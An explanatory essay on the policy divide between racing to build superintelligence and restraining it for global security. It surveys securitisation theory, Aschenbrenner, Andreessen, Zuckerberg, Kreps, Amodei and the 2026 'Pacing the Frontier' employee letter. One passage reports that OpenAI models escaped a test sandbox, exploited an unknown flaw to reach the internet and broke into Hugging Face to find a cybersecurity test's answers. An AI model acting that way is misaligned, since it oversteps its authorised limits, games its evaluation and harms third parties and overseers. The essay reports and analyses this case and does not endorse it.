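# The division between racing to build powerful AI and protecting global security

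## What the division is and who stands where

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast anyone should build the most powerful AI. Some want to build it as quickly as possible, or at least before a rival does. Others put the security of the whole world, and ultimately the survival of humanity, ahead of any national or commercial lead, and want to slow, limit or stop development. The United States and China are at the centre of the dispute because most of the leading developers work there. Both sides talk about security but want to secure different things, which makes the argument harder to follow.

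### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model handles a wide variety of tasks, while older systems did one job. The word "frontier" entered diplomacy at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the summit's declaration identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI.

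Several companies openly aim to build two kinds of AI beyond today's most advanced systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then, and a few people say AGI is already here. Those who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually expect a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

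Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails, the outcome that worries people most is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Some definitions are broader. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) includes any case where a model strays so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent the unwanted result. By that definition, a company could lose control of a single model without humanity losing control of civilisation. Legislators have also taken up the idea, and *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

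An AI race is competition in which each company or state speeds up because it expects the others to. That expectation is enough to start a race, even if nobody wants domination. Between states this is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose officials in Washington come to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They fund a crash programme, which they see as defensive. Officials in Beijing cannot tell a defensive superintelligence from an offensive one, so they fund their own, and Washington's fear now looks justified.

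Rendall and colleagues think the belief alone could start the loop, and they find that the narrative of a race is already established in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In September 2026 The New York Times reported President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

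### Protecting a nation and protecting humanity

In international relations, securitisation theory offers a vocabulary for the disagreement about what to secure. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed it in the 1990s. The theory holds that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the existence of something valued, and an audience accepts the claim. Governments can then take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reduces the analysis to a few questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

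Security usually means the security of a state. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver considered security for larger groups, though they granted that speakers struggle to find an audience for claims about the whole world. Macrosecuritisation, in the sense that matters for AI, treats humanity as the thing to protect.

Export controls, secrecy and speed all count as protection if the threat is a rival's superintelligence. But if the threat is superintelligence itself, whoever builds it, then speed adds to the danger, and protection means mutual restraint and some way of checking that others keep to it.

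Nathan Sears named the wider aim "existential security" in *Existential Security* (2020). He argued that policy had two established frameworks, human security, which aims to protect individuals, and national security, which aims to protect states. Neither suits human-made threats that could bring down civilisation or end the species. Existential security aims to protect humankind. Sears warned that applying the national security framework to such threats could make them worse, and he later tested this claim against the history of nuclear weapons and other dangers.

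His proposal has its own difficulty, which Hobson and Corry (2023) emphasize in *Existential security*. Humanity has no government, so some particular group has to define its interest and choose the emergency measures. They fear that this group would be a global security elite working inside the existing hierarchy of states and calling its own interests universal. The objection leaves open whether the danger is real, but it matters for enforcement, since a ban that two or three powers police on everyone's behalf might protect humanity and also entrench those powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* instead recommends managing AI as a risk within ordinary policymaking, arguing that rival security framings produce contradictory policies.

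### From the "artilect war" to the 2023 letters

In 1989 Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, predicted that people would divide politically over superhuman machines. He wrote that the chief issue in world politics would one day be whether humans or "artilects" (his word for artificial intellects) should be the dominant species. He also thought that military powers would refuse to stop racing in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers, and that a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban was unlikely to exist in time.

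By 2008, de Garis's *The Artilect War* described three parties. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, partly out of something like religious awe and partly because economic and military momentum carries them along. "Terrans" oppose building them because artilects might come to regard people as pests and would behave in ways too complex to predict, and because the Cosmists would be gambling with other people's lives. "Cyborgs" hope to avoid the choice by adding artilect components to their own brains, though Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect. De Garis expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions, because the Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed and the Cosmists would know it.

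His evidence for the war is thin. He extended a curve of deaths in major wars from Napoleon onwards, and he reported that audiences at his talks split between 60/40 and 40/60 on whether to build. His argument about military momentum has held up better, and he had already named China and the United States as the two countries that could not risk falling behind. But few people who argue for speed today are Cosmists in his sense, because most of them expect humans to stay in charge.

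For years the dispute stayed among technologists, but it became a public political issue in 2023 with two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a call for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. Its signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". No pause followed. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes the official response as summits, statements and frameworks with little that anyone could enforce.

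Then in May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the statement and continued to build AI.

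Commentators nonetheless divided the debate into two sides. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman that November, Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect about a debate between "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists.

### How recent writers divide the field

Later schemes are finer, and they disagree partly because they sort by different things.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts people by what they predict. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that superintelligence will escape human control and that humanity will die out or permanently lose its power. People in these two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control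 of it. People who hold the replacement doctrine reject that shared forecast. They expect AI to take over much human work, for better or worse, without giving one state control of the world or ending the species. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper's scheme still identifies the central disagreement between racing and stopping better than rival schemes do.

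In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) divide people into three groups by which risks they take seriously, and read one manifesto-like text for each group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute represents those who fear extinction, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who see regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute represents critical scholars, who care about present harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each group treats the future as more settled than it is, which narrows what governments think they can do. One text per group is a small sample, and manifestos tend to come from the most committed people.

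In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides the community into two camps by the policy they favor. Camp A considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B wants nobody to race to it. Both camps signed the 2023 extinction statement, but they split over a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, and none signed.

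The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "AI triad" for accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics, a grouping based on general outlook. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, which describes a debate he moderated in November 2025, accelerationists see AI as a force for progress, safetyists fear existential risk, and skeptics distrust predictions of both salvation and doom and look at how AI deepens existing inequalities. Tran matches each outlook to a programme: voluntary industry standards for accelerationists, licences and audits before release for safetyists, and consumer protection and antitrust law for skeptics.

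Laid side by side, the schemes line up roughly like this.

| Scheme | Closest to racing | Closest to stopping | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amadori and colleagues | Dominance doctrine | Extinction doctrine | Replacement doctrine |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Accelerationists | Existential-risk proponents | Critical AI scholars |
| Tegmark | Camp A | Camp B | Everyone outside AI safety |
| Zittrain's triad | Accelerationists | Safetyists | Skeptics |

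The racing column includes people with different views. Andreessen wants growth and expects markets to spread it. Believers in the dominance doctrine want to build powerful AI before China does, and many in Camp A would prefer slower development but do not expect it. The last column is just as mixed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tran counts as skeptics, call AI a "normal" technology like electricity, while the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems outright.

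### Why two camps are too few

Readers of Tegmark's post quickly objected to his division into two camps. Some feared that naming sides would harden them. One reader, whose position fits neither camp, favored trying for global coordination and investing in safety in case that fails, without expecting a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. An OpenAI employee agreed that AI needs regulation but declined to sign the 2025 statement because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban might drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark mentioned an employee of a top company who would have signed if not for the harm to their career, so a person's employer is a poor guide to their views.

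Governments and companies also hold both views. Writing for the Internet Governance Project in August 2026, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller described two narratives behind AI policy, one of catastrophe and one of a race with China. He wrote that many of the big players "want to believe both at the same time".

Mueller's best example is the summer of 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that credited American success to light regulation. It also asked developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release, and stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government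 lifted the ban on June 30. Mueller also faults Anthropic for backing an international effort to pace AI development while wanting to deny advanced chips to China, whose cooperation that effort would need.

Mueller goes a little too far in calling this incoherent. A government can want a lead over China so that it can slow down later without falling behind, and a company can ask for limits on everyone while it competes without them. But nobody can fully serve both aims in certain decisions, such as whether to sell chips to China or share safety research with it.

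Grouping people by what they would do about the race, and why, is more useful than grouping them by camp. The Trump administration, at least when it talks of winning, holds that the United States must come first because the winner will set the terms for everyone else. Tegmark's Camp A, in which he includes Amodei, wants careful developers to reach superintelligence first because it believes somebody will build it anyway. Tegmark and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the race for the sake of human survival. Narayanan, Kapoor and Mueller, for somewhat different reasons, doubt that there is a race to win.

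## The case for winning the race

People who want to build powerful AI quickly make three separate arguments. Some say that the country that leads in AI will dominate the rest, so a dictatorship must not be the first to build it. Others say that delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, and that safety rules mostly protect the biggest companies. A few scholars say that a fast transition would leave rival states less time to misjudge one another. These arguments often appear together but lead to different policies. People who fear China want tighter security at AI laboratories, while people who fear concentrated power may want to release the models publicly.

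### Aschenbrenner's argument from national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the fullest version of the national-security argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024. He had been a researcher at OpenAI until the company fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to profit if investors believed him. He considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence soon after.

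The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, relies on the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions and sensors.

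He argues that superintelligence could open a gap of that size very quickly. Billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's was, and if AI sharply speeds up AI research, a few months might be enough. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

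Aschenbrenner acknowledged that China was behind in 2024. But China had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he expected it to steal whatever algorithms it lacked. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He therefore wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build its computing clusters at home and have AI companies work with the military and intelligence agencies.

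Aschenbrenner finds losing intolerable because the likely winner is a dictatorship. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots would not refuse, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent, so a ruler with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Aschenbrenner says his argument does not depend on Americans having better values. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can still experiment and correct their mistakes.

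He rejects a treaty. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. But a state that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain a permanent lead within months. He would rather the United States build a clear lead first and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

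### How Washington took up the argument

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

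The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission described the US and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That judgement covers critical technologies in general, so it is weak support for a crash programme to build AGI. China could be level in batteries or drones without trying to build AGI.

The Trump administration published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The introduction declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. The government's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, lists three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The Hill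 found that outside observers generally agreed that the race was intense and that winning it mattered.

But this is a different race from Aschenbrenner's. An ecosystem is the chips, data centres, models and software that other countries build on, and a country can hold 60% of that market or 40%. Coming second would be costly, but it would hardly mean subjugation. The plan also calls for the government to evaluate national-security risks in frontier models and to invest in biosecurity, so it evidently treats racing as compatible with taking some precautions.

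President Trump had to state his position more bluntly in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A reporter asked Trump about it the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

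On September 14 Trump went further. In posts described by Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, he called the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where Xi had announced it. In a post quoted in The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, concluded that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely until something went badly wrong.

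### The premises, and which of them are about values

Written out in steps, the national-security argument looks like this:

1. Someone will probably build superintelligence soon, and the first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers. *(Empirical.)*
2. China wants to be first, and could be if the United States slowed down. *(Empirical.)*
3. No agreement to slow down would hold, because cheating would pay too well. *(Empirical.)*
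4. The winner will be able to control what it builds. *(Empirical.)*
5. Domination by an authoritarian state, perhaps forever, would be a catastrophe, and American leadership would be far better. *(A value judgement, though it depends on a forecast of how each state would behave.)*
6. Preventing that catastrophe justifies the extra danger that racing creates. *(A value judgement.)*

Therefore the United States and its allies should build superintelligence before China does.

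Few Western critics reject the fifth premise outright, though some would not trust any government with that much power. Most of the dispute is about facts. For instance, the evidence on China's aims is mixed, and a state that believed the first premise about its rival would have a reason to attack before the rival finished.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the claim about nuclear powers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every enemy warhead in one attempt, without having rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous lead in its economy and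 conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a country could survive coming second, and the argument for racing loses much of its urgency. Aschenbrenner would say that superintelligence will produce weapons nobody has thought of yet, which is possible but makes the premise very hard to test.

The main objection, though, concerns control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of the race believe, then racing towards it invites a great-power war, raises the chance that nobody controls the result, and concentrates extraordinary power even if the "right" side wins. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race if it could trust the other to hold back, and concludes that cooperation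 is achievable.

The premise about treaties depends heavily on the premise about control, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government values winning alone at 100, a lasting mutual halt at 60, and loss of control at −1,000. If *p* is its chance of keeping control, the expected value of breaking the agreement is 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which exceeds 60 only if *p* is above about 96%. A government that put its chances at 80% would do better to keep its word. If it valued loss of control at only −100, the threshold would fall to 80%. So Aschenbrenner's claim that the temptation to cheat would wreck any treaty assumes that governments are fairly confident of controlling superintelligence, or are not very worried about what happens if they fail.

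Aschenbrenner replies that leaders will not reason this way under pressure, because any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that its place in the world is at stake, and will worry that the other side is about to cheat. He accepts that the safety risks will be extreme, and wants a lead of about two years so that the United States can use some of that time for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He writes that a lead of two months would leave no margin. Trump denies that the danger is real. A reader can accept Aschenbrenner's argument and reject Trump's, but Aschenbrenner's depends almost entirely on whether the lead is long enough and whether the United States would really use it for safety. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics.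 This is a problem for his argument, because the plan for using the lead is a forecast about politics.

### Progress, delay and the fear of centralised power

Accelerationists argue that AI could do so much for people that delaying it would be harmful. Their best-known text is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. The manifesto argues that technology is the main source of growth and that growth is the main source of human welfare. It says AI could prevent deaths from causes as different as pandemics and car crashes, so people would die if its development were slowed, and it calls those preventable deaths "a form of murder". Andreessen's favorite precedent was civilian nuclear power, which he believed excessive caution had stifled.

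The same year, Andreessen made the argument about incumbents using an economist's story about alcohol prohibition. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was harmful, and "bootleggers" supported it because it made them rich. He wrote that some people who call for AI regulation are sincere, but that the chief executives who join them stand to gain a cartel that the government protects from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he also had a financial interest.

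Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was a more radical movement that began online in 2022. Its main theorist, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that intelligent civilisation is such a system. He concluded that people should help it grow instead of controlling it centrally. In its founding texts, the movement professed no special loyalty to biological life. That puts some e/acc followers close to de Garis's Cosmists, whereas Andreessen expected AI to remain a tool under human control.

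A serious argument against delaying advanced AI is that it could prevent many deaths in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million preventable deaths. The usual objection is that slowing down could save more lives by reducing the risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so removing it would justify a delay of about 13 years, even without counting future generations. Andreessen replied that the risk is nowhere near one percent, because AI is code that people write and run, and it has no desires of its own. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely extinction is and whether slowing down would make it less likely.

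Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, updated this tradition on August 10, 2026 with his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He assumes superintelligence is coming and asks who will have it. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He says the same about cybersecurity and business. He also argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralisation, and that the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself.

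Zuckerberg also draws on the national-security argument. He writes that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, because rivals copy innovations within months and even a two-month advantage is very valuable. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that a two-month lead was the situation to avoid. Zuckerberg makes an exception for times when American companies are further ahead, because taking longer over new risks may then be safer. He also wants developers to give the government early versions of models during training, so that officials can protect critical systems without delaying the release.

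Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was quick to criticise Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. Spreading such models widely helps defenders only where defence is about as easy as attack. That may be true of software, since the same model that finds a flaw can help to fix it. It is much less clear for biology, where one person with a pathogen could do harm faster than a billion people could make vaccines. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there is little precedent, and would rather control the physical materials than the knowledge.

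Zuckerberg responds to the concern about loss of control by arguing that many AI agents serving many people would check one another, as competing interests do in an economy. But he acknowledges that an AI system that improves itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else's systems combined. His solution is for several companies to reach that stage at around the same time, while most computing power continues to serve ordinary people's goals. He adds that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if those agents are trustworthy, so mass adoption would mean that developers had solved alignment. That inference is the weakest step in the essay, because years of good help with shopping and homework are little evidence of how a much more capable system would act if it could escape correction.

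The complaint about incumbents is stronger, though the people who make it do not always apply it consistently. Trump asked when anyone had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would bankrupt the leading companies cannot also protect them. Legislators can in any case exempt small developers, and California reserved the heaviest duties in Senate Bill 53 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta is also an incumbent and would benefit from the policies Zuckerberg recommends.

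### Kreps on speed and stability

In her chapter of the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far along their rivals are. That uncertainty worsens the security dilemma. AI adds to the problem because progress is hidden in code and private data centres, where governments cannot count it as they once counted missiles. Shortening this period would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement.

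Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She thinks of it more as "cognitive infrastructure", a system for prediction and planning, than as a weapon. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could simulate how the other side would interpret it and where the crisis might spread. If rival states ran separate simulations with shared methods, they might reach similar forecasts of each move's consequences, even while they distrusted each other's intentions. She considers a world AGI under the United Nations politically and technically implausible.

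Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the opposing case in the same volume, arguing that speed is itself the danger because companies and countries desperate to be first will cut corners on safety and security. Kreps anticipates part of this argument, granting that flawed systems could mislead the governments that rely on them. She answers that acceleration has to come with "structured transparency". States could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use to show what they were doing without opening their laboratories to inspectors.

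Most of her argument depends on that condition. Openness would reduce misjudgement at any speed, but a state that is racing has good reasons to avoid it, as Kreps admits when she compares transparency to a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's programme of locked-down laboratories would produce the secrecy she fears. Her historical example, the crises between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962, also supports her argument less than it seems to. The United States had the bomb throughout that period and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, so the arrival of the weapon did not end the uncertainty.

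The argument also depends on timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would be a long and dangerous wait. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do, and there is little to gain by shortening it further.

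## The case for building it first in order to build it safely

Some of the people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe run the companies building it. Anthropic kept building AI after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026, at the start of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to wield it.

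The argument for this position has three steps. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part. It is therefore better that a careful developer leads than a careless one. And the leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, which a company struggling to keep up cannot do. Unlike Trump or Andreessen, people who argue this way accept that the danger is real, so their case depends on whether leading makes AI safer.

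### What a careful leader is meant to achieve

Amodei gave a short version of the case on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). If companies like his refused to build, he wrote, people would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology. But building too fast would be reckless. The harm of delay is personal for him because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He proposes a middle way, a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as performance.

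Amodei set out the mechanism on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. A company that does these things well can publish its methods for others to copy and put pressure on rivals through the job market. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

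Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he admits to a tension, since a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards and also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade, because a company that races to set an example pushes its rivals to match its speed as well as its safety practices. He also considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

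A lead over China is supposed to give the United States time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination. Aschenbrenner's plan uses the same figures. Amodei likes export controls because they offer a way to stay ahead without speeding up AI development. Anthropic also argues, in a post describing two scenarios for 2028, that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has kept its advantage in compute.

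### How the position moved in 2026

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He now believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

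Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. But Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, saying in a passage quoted by Dawn that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The following week, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

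In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Altman told Axios and other reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development. He also said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

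### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the full text. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need the option to slow down, but competition discourages any one company or government from doing so alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

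They do not ask anyone to slow down now, propose a speed limit, name the conditions that would justify one, or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan they did not want a pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote when he signed that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

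The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day on the code-sharing site GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The count had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The table uses the first-day list, plus Andrew Trask's estimates, quoted by Mowshowitz, of the share of each company's staff who had signed. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by headcounts from LinkedIn.

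| Employer | First-day signatures | Share of signatures | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. The most prominent signers from OpenAI were Pachocki and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Mowshowitz found xAI, Elon Musk's company, conspicuously absent.

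Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI, which Altman said had helped shape the wording, was a little more cautious. It said the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future".

About 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed by that evening. Their signatures are weak evidence about the other 96%, many of whom do not work on models, and signing was easier once an employer had endorsed the text. But they are good evidence that worry about the pace is common among the people in charge of the research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement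 by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz replies that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that, awkwardly, the same companies had championed openness days earlier in a letter about open-weight models, though Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Such models would make it hard for a government to pace AI, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

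### What the chief executives said in September

The sponsors of three state AI safety laws did not want to wait for Washington. In early September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately. Within days Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards.

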